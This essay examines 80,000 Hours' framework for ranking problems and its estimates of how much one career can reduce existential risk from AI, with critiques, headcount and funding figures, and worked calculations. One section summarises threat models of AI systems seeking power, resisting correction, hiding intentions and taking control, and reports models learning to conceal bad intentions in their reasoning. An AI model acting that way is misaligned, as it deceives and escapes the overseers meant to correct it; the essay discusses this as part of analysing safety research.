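# 80,000 Hours' estimates of how much one career can reduce existential risk from AI

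## How does 80,000 Hours compare the world's problems?

80,000 Hours is a non-profit that helps people use their careers to do good. It offers free articles, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advice, and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. Benjamin Todd co-founded it as a student society in Oxford, ran it for its first ten years and then became its president. Benjamin Hilton, a former British civil servant, was a research analyst there, according to 80,000 Hours' *Author archive*. He wrote some of its problem profiles, which each assess how pressing one global problem is for someone choosing a career. He later became head of alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

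The organization also keeps a ranked list of global problems. Risks from AI have been at the top since 2016, according to 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). The list ranks problems by marginal impact, the difference one more person or dollar would make, rather than by how much harm each problem does, because a reader is deciding where to put only one career. If thousands of people already work on a problem, they have probably taken the best opportunities, and a newcomer will add less than the average person already there. 80,000 Hours suggests imagining a "world portfolio", the ideal allocation of people and money across all problems, and looking for the problems that fall furthest short of it. One of its examples is preventing engineered pandemics, which receives $1–2 billion a year, about one five-hundredth of what climate change receives.

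The comparison also relies on expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. 80,000 Hours' *Expected value* uses the example of a rescue effort with a 10% chance of saving 100 people. It saves ten lives in expectation, and so does an effort with a 20% chance of saving 50. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The exact boundary is contested. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses, for example, whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. 80,000 Hours gives weight to all future generations, so in its view a small change in existential risk can outweigh very large benefits to people alive today.

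### The formula

Holden Karnofsky developed the underlying framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the foundation Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt made it quantitative in late 2014. This history comes from *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to help others most effectively. Robert Wiblin wrote up the method for 80,000 Hours in 2016, and the organization has revised it several times since. The current version is *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.

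What a person choosing a career wants to know is the good done per extra person. Nobody can measure that directly for most problems, so 80,000 Hours splits it into three ratios:

- Scale = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Solvability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person

Multiplying the three factors together cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", leaving good done per extra person.

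For example, suppose a disease costs the world 10 million years of healthy life annually, 1,000 people work on it, and doubling their number would solve 10% of the problem. One more person is a thousandth of that doubling, and so would solve about a thousandth of the 10%, or 0.01% of the problem. That would save about 1,000 years of healthy life per year.

Until February 2017, 80,000 Hours scored solvability qualitatively. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017) redefined it as the percentage of the problem that a doubling of resources would be expected to solve, which let the units cancel. It also limited the neglectedness score to direct effort, so the assessor now accounts for money and labor that reduce a problem unintentionally when scoring solvability. For example, few people study the causes of ageing directly, but general biomedical research makes much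 of the progress, so doubling the small direct effort would achieve less than its size suggests.

### The scores

Problems differ so widely on these ratios that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a factor of ten. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the assessor adds the three scores instead of multiplying the ratios. Some rows from the rubrics:

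| Score | Scale: solving the problem cuts extinction risk by | Neglectedness: current direct effort | Solvability: doubling direct effort solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | – | – |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 a year or less, or at most 1 full-time worker | – |
| 8 | 0.001% | $10 million a year, or 100 staff | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | $100 million a year, or 1,000 staff | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion a year, or 10,000 staff | 1% |
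| 0 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion a year, or 1 million staff | 0.01% |

The cuts in extinction risk are best read as absolute changes, in percentage points, because 80,000 Hours treats each figure as interchangeable with an equal percentage rise in the expected value of the future. A fall in risk from 10% to 9% is a cut of one percentage point but a relative cut of 10%, and a 10% relative cut in a small risk would raise the future's expected value by far less than 10%.

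80,000 Hours also measures scale with other yardsticks, for problems that have little to do with extinction. A score of 12 also represents saving 100 million years of healthy life each year, for example by curing cancer. Ending extreme poverty scores 14, the same as reducing extinction risk by one percentage point. If a problem registers on several yardsticks, only the largest effect counts. The comparisons depend heavily on the exchange rates between yardsticks, which are judgment calls that 80,000 Hours describes as extremely uncertain and does not fully explain. 80,000 Hours accepts that someone who rejected its views on AI, future generations and speculative work would rank factory farming and global health relatively higher. It adds that AI could plausibly still rank first for someone who cared only about people alive today but expected transformative AI by 2030.

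When a problem's funding and staff numbers give different neglectedness scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lower one, because that measure covers most of the resources. Its example is a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time workers, which it scores at 4 instead of 6, although its own table gives $10 billion a 2. 80,000 Hours also assumes that any problem already attracts at least $1 million, unless a comprehensive search has shown otherwise.

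80,000 Hours scores personal fit, meaning how likely a person is to excel at a given kind of work, separately and doesn't use that score in its problem profiles. Someone who could become a world leader in a field gets 4 points, a reasonable match gets 2, and a person with no relevant skills or no chance of being motivated gets 0. The best match is therefore worth a hundred times the worst. To justify this range, 80,000 Hours says that top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

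### The organization's own caveats

Narrowly defined problems score better than broad ones. Malaria, for example, will look more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it. A motivated assessor could raise almost any problem's score by defining it more narrowly, so comparisons are fair only between problems of similar breadth.

80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking when two total scores differ by 4 points or more, a factor of at least 100. It regards a gap of 3 points (a factor of about 30) or fewer as a close call, so it allows for very large errors. It also publishes a table that converts total scores into risk reduced per person, but recommends using the scores only for comparisons.

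Some totals differ by 8 points, which would make work on one problem 10,000 times as effective as work on another. 80,000 Hours does not believe the real difference is that large, because a very high score may reflect an unnoticed mistake, and work on a seemingly unimportant problem may prove useful in unforeseen ways. On its current list page, it estimates that work on the most pressing problems is between 100 and 1,000 times as effective as work on familiar causes, such as education in rich countries.

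### Does neglectedness deserve its place?

In *Against neglectedness* (2017), Arepo, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized the formula on three grounds. First, it breaks down if nobody works on a problem yet, because adding one person is then an infinite percentage increase. Second, the terms that cancel could be replaced with an unrelated quantity, such as the number of dragons in *Game of Thrones*, without changing the answer. Third, percentage increases depend on what other people did earlier. A $100 gift on top of $100,000 is an increase of 0.1%, while a $200 gift on top of $1 million is an increase of only 0.02%.

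One commenter replied that division by zero is rarely a problem, since most people are considering fields much larger than their own contribution. The commenter also defended using terms that cancel, because the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. That seems enough to answer the objection about dragons, since a researcher can count the people working on a problem, but it doesn't settle what the count is evidence for.

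St Jules (2020), in *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability*, pointed out that the formula alone doesn't determine whether returns diminish. Suppose each person solves the same amount of a problem, however many people already work on it. A field ten times as large is a tenth as neglected, but doubling it adds ten times as many people and solves ten times as much, so solvability is ten times higher and crowding makes no difference. Crowding counts against a field only if solvability rises by a smaller factor than neglectedness falls. If solvability stays constant as the field grows, each doubling solves the same share of the problem, and returns are logarithmic. An assessor who scores solvability from a general impression and then deducts points for crowding has therefore assumed logarithmic returns, perhaps without noticing.

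80,000 Hours defends that assumption by arguing that people take the best opportunities first, so diminishing returns are the norm, and the decline is most likely logarithmic. It thinks increasing returns are more likely within single organizations than across a whole problem. The theory comes largely from Cotton-Barratt, who argued that the expected benefits of work on a problem of unknown difficulty should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources devoted to it. Cotton-Barratt considered whole fields rather than single problems in *Areas of endeavour*, and named the idea in *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015).

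Arepo argues that diminishing returns need to be checked empirically in each field. Early workers may spend years finding out which opportunities are good, so later arrivals may do better. People also don't reliably take the best opportunities first. Of the 76 UK-based animal charities on a Wikipedia list, Arepo counted four that appeared to focus on factory farming. A commenter replied that even if earlier arrivals choose at random, they will take some of the best opportunities by chance, so returns still diminish for a newcomer who chooses better than they did. This argument shows that returns diminish, but not that a field ten times as large offers a newcomer a tenth as much, which the scoring requires if solvability stays the same.

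The dispute matters for AI because making an AI system safe may be a "clustered value" problem, Arepo's term for one that yields little or no benefit until somebody completes the solution. Eradicating a disease is an example, and AI safety is another if any deviation from perfect programming would be disastrous. Somebody has to do all the work, including the hard parts, so the idea that early contributors make easy gains hardly applies. But 80,000 Hours scores problems by expected value, so a 10% chance of solving a whole problem counts the same as certainly solving a tenth of it. If a person has no idea how much work a solution requires, and thinks each order of magnitude equally likely, every doubling of effort has the same chance of reaching it. Expected returns are then logarithmic, even though the benefit arrives all at once. This doesn't hold for somebody with good reason to think a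 solution lies just beyond the present level of effort, who could rationally join a crowded field.

A smaller problem is that the formula measures solvability over a whole doubling of effort, but the reader is only one person. If returns diminish, the first part of a doubling achieves more than the last, so the formula understates what a newcomer can do. With logarithmic returns, the true figure is about 1.44 times the formula's, a difference of a third of a point on the scoring scale, which would rarely matter.

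Arepo also complained that the framework neglects differences between people. Arepo argued that a few individuals doing unusual things solve a disproportionate share of problems, and that someone may have far more to offer one cause than another. 80,000 Hours replied by pointing to its personal fit score, which has a hundredfold range. The two positions are close, because a 4-point bonus for personal fit is as large as the gap in scores at which 80,000 Hours begins to trust a ranking.

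### Errors that move together

Multiplying three best guesses gives the right expected value only if the uncertainties are unrelated. St Jules showed that the result is too high when the factors are negatively correlated and too low when they are positively correlated, with no general limit on the error. To use invented numbers, a problem might be equally likely to have a scale of 100 and a solvability of 1, or a scale of 1 and a solvability of 100. Each factor averages 50.5, and the product of the averages is about 2,550. But the true product is 100 in both cases, so the estimate is about 25 times too high, or nearly 3 points. St Jules gives AI as one example of a possible correlation, because how powerful AI becomes probably affects both how much is at stake and how hard the problem is to solve. If greater stakes go with greater difficulty, multiplying separate averages will make the problem's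 score too high.

Careless use of logarithms can produce the opposite error. Suppose a cause has a 10% chance of being worth 1 billion units of value and a 90% chance of being worth 1 million. Its expected value is about 101 million. An assessor who averages the scores of the two outcomes, instead of scoring the expected value, underrates the cause by 3.4 points, or about fiftyfold. It is unclear how often such mistakes have changed a decision. When a reader asked for examples, St Jules could offer only 80,000 Hours' neglectedness score of 2 for health in poor countries. Spending on it was about $300 billion a year, and even $100 billion should score 0.

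Because of these uncertainties, 80,000 Hours puts limited weight on the scores. It advises checking them against common sense and other kinds of evidence, and directly comparing the cost-effectiveness of past programs where good data exist, which is often the case in global health but seldom in political advocacy or original research. In the discussion of Arepo's essay, a reply on the organization's behalf said that its overall view already placed AI safety and climate change closer together than a naive use of the framework would, though in the same order. The organization no longer gives the problems on its list numerical scores, and instead ranks them by judgment after consulting its staff and outside advisers.

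## What do its AI profiles say about scale, neglectedness and solvability?

Without numerical scores, readers have to piece together 80,000 Hours' assessment of AI from its articles. *The case for reducing existential risks* (Todd, 2017) gave an early estimate. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), then the organization's longest problem profile, went much further. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (2025) replaced it. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who writes for the organization, explained in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI* (2025) that the old profile made a mostly theoretical case and covered several dangers, while the new one concentrates on AI systems that seek power and draws on recent experiments. In February 2026, Qureshi published a broader overview, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*.

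The argument about power-seeking comes largely from a report by the researcher Joe Carlsmith. Companies want AI systems that can carry out long projects with little supervision, because such systems could replace a great deal of human labor. These systems would work toward long-term goals, and developers can't yet reliably control which goals a system acquires in training. For example, researchers trained an AI to win a simple racing game, but it learned to chase a coin it had always seen along the way, and sometimes lost when the coin was off the shortest route. A system can achieve almost any long-term goal more easily if it has more resources, and less easily if it is switched off or retrained. A capable system with the wrong goal would have reasons to gather power, resist correction and hide its intentions. Millions of copies, working throughout the economy, might be able to take control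 from humans permanently. Developers might deploy such systems anyway, because the systems seemed safe or a rival was close behind.

Parts of this text quickly became outdated. 80,000 Hours wrote in 2025 that existing systems lacked long-term goals, a strong understanding of their own situation and highly advanced capabilities. By February 2026 it was reporting that coding agents completed extended tasks on a computer with far less human involvement, although they still couldn't do most work lasting days. Since then, agents have begun to do some software engineering work of that length.

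### Scale

Todd reached his estimate of 3.75%, or about 4%, by multiplying two figures from a 2017 survey of 350 researchers who had published at top AI conferences. The median estimate was a 75% chance that machines would outperform humans at all work tasks by the end of the century, and the researchers thought that developing such machines had a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. The article warned that answers varied a lot with the wording of the questions. It added that people who make their living from AI are probably too optimistic about it, and that specialists in existential risk are probably too pessimistic, because they chose their field believing the danger is large. A later revision added estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over the next century.

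Hilton also arrived at around 10% over 100 years, but called it an overall guess based on other people's estimates and published no calculation. Hilton thought that experts who put the risk at 0.5%, or at well above 50%, could be right. When a reader asked who believed the higher figures, a commenter named two AI safety researchers, Nate Soares and Evan Hubinger, who had both given about 80%. The rise from 4% to 10% is poor evidence that the danger grew between 2017 and 2022, because the two figures rest on different sources and Hilton's also covers harm that people cause deliberately with AI.

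80,000 Hours gives no overall figure in its 2025 profile. It says it feels very uncertain and reports other people's estimates. Several of these come from superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events.

| Who made the estimate | Year | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5%, later above 10% |
| Carlsmith's 12 reviewers | 2021 | The same | From 0.00002% to more than 77% |
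| Superforecasters consulted by Carlsmith | 2023 | The same | 0.3%, then 1% after discussion |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in that tournament | 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| AI researchers surveyed by Katja Grace | 2023 | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, with no date | 5% |

These numbers can't simply be averaged, because they concern different outcomes and periods. Even within one group, the method of averaging matters. The median of the reviewers' estimates is about 3%, but the mean is about 17%, because three of them answered 30% or more. Someone who wanted an expected value and trusted all twelve equally would use the mean, so a few very worried people would largely determine the result. The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers had a similar spread. According to 80,000 Hours, between a third and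 a half of them put the risk at 10% or higher.

80,000 Hours thinks all these groups might give higher figures now, because powerful AI seems closer and there may be less time to prepare. It also argues that even a 1% chance of extinction deserves serious attention. The 2026 overview gives no overall figure either, so Hilton's 10% is still the latest overall estimate in the organization's main AI articles. The overview does acknowledge that many credible people think the risks are lower than 80,000 Hours does.

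### Neglectedness

The published counts have grown enormously, partly because the field grew and partly because the definitions changed.

| Date of estimate | People working on the problem | Annual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | About 20, on technical research only | $10 million |
| August 2022 | About 300 (90% interval 100 to 1,500) | $50 million, for 2020 |
| December 2022 | About 400 (90% interval 200 to 1,000) | No new figure |
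| 2025 | "A few thousand" | No new figure |

Hilton based the count of 300 on AI Watch, a database of organizations and their staff, and judged what proportion of the people listed at each organization worked directly on reducing existential risk from AI. The total could be too low if the database missed organizations, or too high if it listed people twice or included people who had left. In the forum discussion, Hilton explained that the definition was strict and excluded people still training for such work, most work on AI ethics, and Hilton's own time writing the profile.

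Hilton compared the $50 million with spending on making AI more capable, which was far harder to measure. The AI company DeepMind spent about £1 billion in 2020. If that was a tenth of the world's total, the total was about £10 billion. Hilton's range ran from $1 billion to $340 billion. According to a footnote, even $1 billion would be around 100 times what was spent on reducing the risks, but it is actually 20 times $50 million. Hilton's central guess is well over 100 times $50 million, so it still supports the point that far more was spent on making AI capable than on reducing its risks.

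Hilton soon revised the headcount and explained the revision in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk* (2023). The new estimate took about two days, compared with three or four hours for the first. The figure based on AI Watch was now about 350 full-time equivalents, as was the figure based on a list of organizations compiled by Stephen McAleese. An estimate adapted from Gavin Leech, with a larger allowance for academics, gave about 680. Hilton took the geometric mean of the three, which limits the effect of one high value, and got around 400. Hilton estimated that about 800 more people worked in supporting roles, though the 90% interval was 2 to 2,357. Hilton stressed that the increase from 300 reflected a better estimate rather than a notable change in the number of researchers. A commenter objected that the count left out many researchers whose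 work was technically indistinguishable from the work it included.

That problem got worse as AI safety became more mainstream. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, counted about 1,100 people, 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organizations, then estimated their staff from their websites. The technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year, which would double it in under four years. But the list includes some people it shouldn't and omits others. Apart Research appears twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. A reader from a Cambridge research center said perhaps only a quarter of its 25 listed staff did relevant work. Another reader, an academic, thought the omissions were larger than the overcounting, because many safety researchers work at universities,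 Chinese institutes and other places that don't describe themselves as AI safety organizations.

80,000 Hours agreed with the academic and raised the total to "a few thousand", without explaining how it chose that figure. That total includes people working on any major risk from AI, so fewer work on power-seeking, the profile's subject. Todd told a reader of his newsletter he was confident that the number working on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) was in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands. He added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, which were still unpublished. The 2026 overview repeats "a few thousand". For comparison, 80,000 Hours notes that a single conservation charity, the Nature Conservancy, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

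At least one rough count from 2026 covers AI companies only. The Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggested that the people who focus on safety at these companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

Funding has grown faster than staff. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of grantmakers last updated on November 1, lists donations totaling about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 total is probably too high for AI safety alone, because it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another, and because its largest item is $1 billion that Coefficient Giving has set aside for catastrophic risks in general. But the table leaves out what AI companies and governments spend on safety themselves. A firmer number is the $351 million that Coefficient Giving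 says it committed in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, which is seven times Hilton's figure for the whole world in 2020.

Much more funding may follow. According to TNW, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has projected that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could together give away about $37 billion a year, though to causes of all kinds.

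On 80,000 Hours' own scoring scale, this growth from $50 million to $1.85 billion a year would lower a problem's neglectedness score by about 3 points. In its 2017 article, the organization wrote that it might switch to a different issue if the resources going into reducing existential risks rose a hundredfold, which it considered a long way off. It was referring to all such risks together, and spending on preventing engineered pandemics has grown far less than that. For AI alone, however, the donations expected for 2026 are about 185 times the $10 million in the 2017 article. 80,000 Hours could still consistently rank AI first, because it now expects powerful systems sooner, but neglectedness is a weaker reason for doing so than it was.

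### Solvability

None of these articles estimates what proportion of the risk a doubling of effort would remove. 80,000 Hours judged in 2017 that existential risks were less solvable than problems in global health, where decades of evidence show what works and results are easier to measure. It thought the scale and neglectedness of existential risks more than made up for this. Hilton called AI risk "moderately tractable" in 2022 because, although progress seemed hard, the field was very young and had many lines of research left to explore. Hilton was highly uncertain about this too, and noted that other people's assessments varied enormously.

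By 2025, 80,000 Hours had more examples to cite, and its case for solvability is mostly a long list of things people could do. Some approaches are meant to give AI systems safe goals. Others are meant to stop a hostile system from doing damage, since the first kind may fail. For example, developers can plant fake passwords that set off an alarm if the system uses them. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge answers they couldn't have checked alone. Governments could require developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it, or make them liable for the harm it causes. The 2026 overview adds a more general reason for optimism, which is that humans have some influence over the outcome because they decide how to design and deploy these systems.

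80,000 Hours also reports evidence that the problem may be hard to solve. Most respondents to Grace's 2023 survey thought that aligning AI was harder than other problems in the field. Training a system on human ratings, the most common way of shaping its behavior, may stop working once people can no longer judge what it produces. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), has argued that such research won't reliably detect deceptive AI.

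Two other objections concern how much an extra person could add. The first is that companies might solve the problem without outside help, since nobody wants to buy a household robot that would turn against its owner. 80,000 Hours replies that a sophisticated system could hide its goals well enough to pass as a good product, and that competition might push companies to release it. The second is that future AI might work so differently that today's research becomes useless. 80,000 Hours thinks that systems built soon, perhaps before 2030, would share important features with current ones, and that many policies would help whatever the technology. These replies are reasonable, but they only show that the work could be useful. Someone who accepts them could still believe that doubling the effort would remove 10% of the risk, or only 0.1%. Those beliefs differ by 4 points on the organization's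 scale, which is enough to change a ranking.

### Could safety work make things worse?

Soon after Hilton published the 2022 profile, a forum user called Sjlver objected that safety researchers can't run controlled trials to see whether their work prevents a catastrophe, so they may not know whether they are raising or lowering the risk. Sjlver added that their results could speed up AI development, spread dangerous information, or make a reckless company look responsible.

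Arden Koehler, then the organization's website director, replied first. Koehler agreed that mistakes were easy to make, but expected the field to do good overall because people who try to achieve something tend to move things in that direction. Koehler also thought doing nothing was unlikely to be the best response, since companies were racing ahead anyway. The difficulty of knowing what works does make the problem less tractable, Koehler accepted, but this did not seem decisive.

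Sjlver answered that interpretability research, for example, could make companies confident enough to deploy a model earlier, and that research on robustness, meaning reliable performance in unfamiliar conditions, makes AI useful for more purposes. Hilton shared the concern but found it hard to believe that a world in which nobody did such work would be safer. Hilton was also less sure than Sjlver that ordinary AI research raises the risk at all. Sjlver replied that companies would probably pay for interpretability and robustness research anyway, so 80,000 Hours should steer people towards work more central to safety.

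That last reply is hard to dismiss, because it concerns the effect of one additional person. Hilton imagines a world without any safety research, which tests the value of the whole field. A newcomer changes only a small part of that field, and might join a project that would have gone ahead anyway. Koehler's argument also depends on people noticing when they go wrong, and feedback on mistakes is scarce in this field.

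80,000 Hours later conceded part of the point in a footnote to its 2025 profile. It says that some safety techniques also make AI more capable, and gives training on human feedback as a possible example. Market incentives may already be enough to produce these techniques, so someone who works on them might bring the safety benefits slightly sooner but leave less time to understand more advanced systems. 80,000 Hours doesn't think this applies to all technical safety work.

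The profile also describes an experiment in which a safety measure backfired. OpenAI researchers trained models not to express bad intentions in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide those intentions while still misbehaving. The scoring framework can't represent work that does harm, because even a very low score on a logarithmic scale stands for a positive amount of good.

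## How much could one more person reduce the risk?

80,000 Hours has rarely quantified what one person can achieve. Its clearest estimate comes from Todd's 2017 article and covers all existential risks, not only AI. 80,000 Hours thought that if 10,000 talented young people devoted their careers to these risks, they could achieve "something like a 1% reduction". Each would save 1,000 lives in expectation, counting only the present generation.

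### What does the 1% mean?

A 1% reduction could mean one percentage point or a hundredth of the current risk. The article assumes a population of 10 billion, which gives the possibilities below. Only the figure of 1,000 lives comes from 80,000 Hours.

| Meaning of "1%" | Risk reduced per person | Present lives saved per person |
|---|---|---|
| One percentage point | 1 in 1 million | 10,000 |
| A hundredth of a 10% risk | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
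| A hundredth of a 3% risk | 1 in 33 million | 300 |

The published figure of 1,000 lives is consistent with a relative cut in a 10% risk. But the article put the chance of extinction in the next century at over 3%, and a few paragraphs earlier Todd had used "1%" to mean one percentage point. The footnote to the estimate doesn't clarify whether the cut is relative or absolute, because it covers only what the same person could achieve by donating. Someone who gave the Against Malaria Foundation $1 million over a lifetime, about a third of an average graduate's income, would save about 130 lives at $7,500 each.

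Every figure in the table is above 130 lives, so the ambiguity didn't affect the article's conclusion. It would matter more at a lower cost per life. Todd's *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem* (2026) cites charities that can save a child's life for $3,000. At that price, the donor would save about 330 people, slightly more than the lowest figure in the table. In a January 2022 comment looking back at the 2017 article, Todd said he would now put less emphasis on asteroids and nuclear war, but he didn't mention the estimate for 10,000 careers.

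### Estimates of cost

In the 2017 article, 80,000 Hours also found it plausible that spending $100 billion would reduce existential risk by over one percentage point during the next century. A reduction of one percentage point is equivalent to saving 100 million present lives, so each life would cost about $1,000. An earlier version gave $10 billion and $100 per life, but the organization replaced these with figures it considered more conservative. It still wouldn't be surprised if the next $1 billion saved lives for under $100 each, if spent on the most neglected risks, such as AI and pandemics.

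The estimates for careers and money are hard to reconcile. At $1,000 per life, a career that saves 1,000 lives is worth $1 million of spending, or $25,000 a year over 40 years. Employing a researcher costs far more than that. If 10,000 careers together reduced the risk by a full percentage point, each would be worth $10 million, or $250,000 a year, which is closer to the cost of employing a researcher. This is some reason to think that Todd meant a percentage point and understated the lives saved, though both estimates are so rough that the mismatch may mean nothing.

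Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, was much more cautious. Lewis examined whether the work is worthwhile for someone who sees little or no value in bringing new people into existence. If everyone died tomorrow, the 7.6 billion people then alive would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. Lewis put the risk of extinction at 1% over the century and assumed that spending $1 billion a year would cut that risk by a relative 1%. This gave about 330,000 years of life saved for each year's spending, at a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life. 80,000 Hours converts this to about $300,000 per life.

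That conversion probably makes Lewis's estimate look worse than it is. Dividing $1 billion by 330,000 years gives about $3,000 per year of life, or $100,000 per life. The mean cost is higher because it gives extra weight to cases in which the money achieves very little. Someone who wants to maximize expected value should instead divide the cost by the expected benefit. Most of the remaining disagreement is about how much risk a given amount of money can remove. On Lewis's assumptions, $100 billion spread over a century reduces the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, compared with a whole percentage point for 80,000 Hours.

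80,000 Hours thinks Lewis is too conservative, partly because it estimates a risk of extinction several times higher. Lewis agreed that the assumptions leaned towards caution. Even under those assumptions, reducing the risk looked like better value than additional healthcare spending in rich countries, though worse than the best work in global health. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reached a view closer to that of 80,000 Hours. It roughly estimated that saving the life of someone alive today costs $375 through work on AI risk and $4,500 through global health work such as distributing bednets.

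### The old score for AI

The scoring framework is a more direct way to estimate how much one person could reduce the risk. 80,000 Hours provides this table as a sanity check on its total scores. The third column restates the percentages as fractions.

| Total score | One extra person reduces existential risk by | As a fraction | Or saves, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0.001% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million years of healthy life |
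| 24 | 0.00001% | 1 in 10 million | 10,000 years |
| 20 | 0.0000001% | 1 in 1 billion | 100 years |

The organization calls these figures "extremely approximate" and advises readers not to put weight on them. It doesn't say how long the extra person has to work. Since the neglectedness score counts full-time staff, "one more person" most naturally means someone who joins the field and stays for as long as the work matters.

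AI once had a total score of 27, from Wiblin's 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours. Wiblin gave it 15 for scale, based on a 1–10% chance of a serious catastrophe within 100 years; 8 for neglectedness, because the field received $10 million a year; and 4 for solvability, because doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. Interpolating in the table above gives a risk reduction of about 0.0003% per person, or 1 in 316,000. This figure is derived, and the organization's warning applies to it as well.

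### A worked example

Newer numbers allow a similar calculation. Most of the inputs come from 80,000 Hours, but the results are not its own estimates. Suppose the risk is R, N people already work on reducing it, and doubling that number would remove a share s of the risk. One more person is 1/N of a doubling, and so reduces the risk by roughly R × s / N.

Hilton's 2022 profile gives an R of 10% and an N of 300. If s is 1%, as Wiblin assumed, the answer is 0.1 × 0.01 / 300, or 1 in 300,000. This is almost the same as the 2017 result, because the estimated risk and the headcount had both roughly tripled. The table below shows results for a range of values of s, and for an N of 3,000, in line with the organization's recent count of "a few thousand".

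| Share of the risk removed per doubling (s) | 300 people already working | 3,000 people already working |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30 million |
| 1% | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 3 million |
| 10% | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 300,000 |

In a population of 8 billion, a 1 in 3 million reduction in risk is equivalent to saving about 2,700 present lives, and a 1 in 30 million reduction to saving about 270. For a reader who thinks the risk is 1% instead of 10%, all these figures are ten times smaller.

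The formula can also reproduce Todd's estimate of 1,000 lives per career. If about 10,000 people already worked on existential risks of all kinds, another 10,000 would be one doubling. With a total risk of 10% and an s of 1%, each newcomer would reduce the risk by 1 in 10 million, as Todd's estimate implies.

### How solvable could the problem be?

Of the three inputs, s has the least evidence behind it. 80,000 Hours considers solvability the hardest factor to score because it requires predicting the future. When it redefined the term in 2017, 80,000 Hours suggested that doubling the resources might solve 10–100% of a problem where progress is easy, but only 1% where progress is slow.

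Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, argued that solvability varies less than people tend to suppose. Kwa started from a baseline in which doubling the resources spent on a problem solves an expected 10% of it. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same expected progress. Kwa thought that most problems with a possible solution, including starting a colony on Mars, are at least that tractable. A problem ten times easier than the baseline would be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rare among those that are large and neglected. Most problems worth considering should therefore fall between 1% and 100% per doubling.

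If Kwa is right, the top row of the table is too pessimistic. With an s of 0.1%, a thousandfold increase in effort would remove only about 1% of the risk. But the argument assumes logarithmic returns, and Kwa listed exceptions, such as problems that may have no solution even in theory and problems that nobody has a plan for solving. Teleportation may be an example of both.

AI safety might be another exception. One commenter on Kwa's post pointed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism, which reportedly saw no promising approach to the core problem. Another said that returns were clearly not logarithmic for Covid. When the disease appeared, doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million obviously wouldn't have gotten a vaccine to billions of people, but doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. A third argued that years of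 work without a solution are evidence that a problem is hard.

The bottom row's assumption that each doubling removes 10% of the remaining risk is also open to doubt. The field has grown from 300 people to 3,000 since 2022, which is 3.3 doublings. At 10% per doubling, that growth would already have eliminated almost 30% of the risk, and nothing in the published forecasts suggests a fall of that size. This is weak evidence, since part of the growth came from counting more kinds of work, and faster progress in AI may have raised the risk at the same time. Still, 1% is easier to defend than 10%, because the field's leading researchers disagree about what would help.

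### The next person and the average person

A newcomer's impact can be far below the field's average. Suppose a field starts with one person, and each doubling removes 1% of an original risk of 10%. By the time it has 3,000 people it has doubled about 11.6 times and removed 11.6% of the risk, an average of 1 in 260,000 per person. But the first 1,500 people did more than nine-tenths of this. The next person reduces the risk by about 1 in 2 million, an eighth of the average. (The table has 1 in 3 million because the simple formula leaves out the factor of 1.44 for logarithmic returns.)

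Newcomers can do better than this by working somewhere less crowded than the field as a whole. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* (2026), Todd discussed the idea that about ten safety-minded people inside a reckless AI company could make it much safer, because they could take the first few opportunities to do so. He warned, though, that most people who disagree with their employer's mission leave within a couple of years. He also cited METR, which measures what AI models can do. It has about 20 useful projects in mind but enough staff for only two or three.

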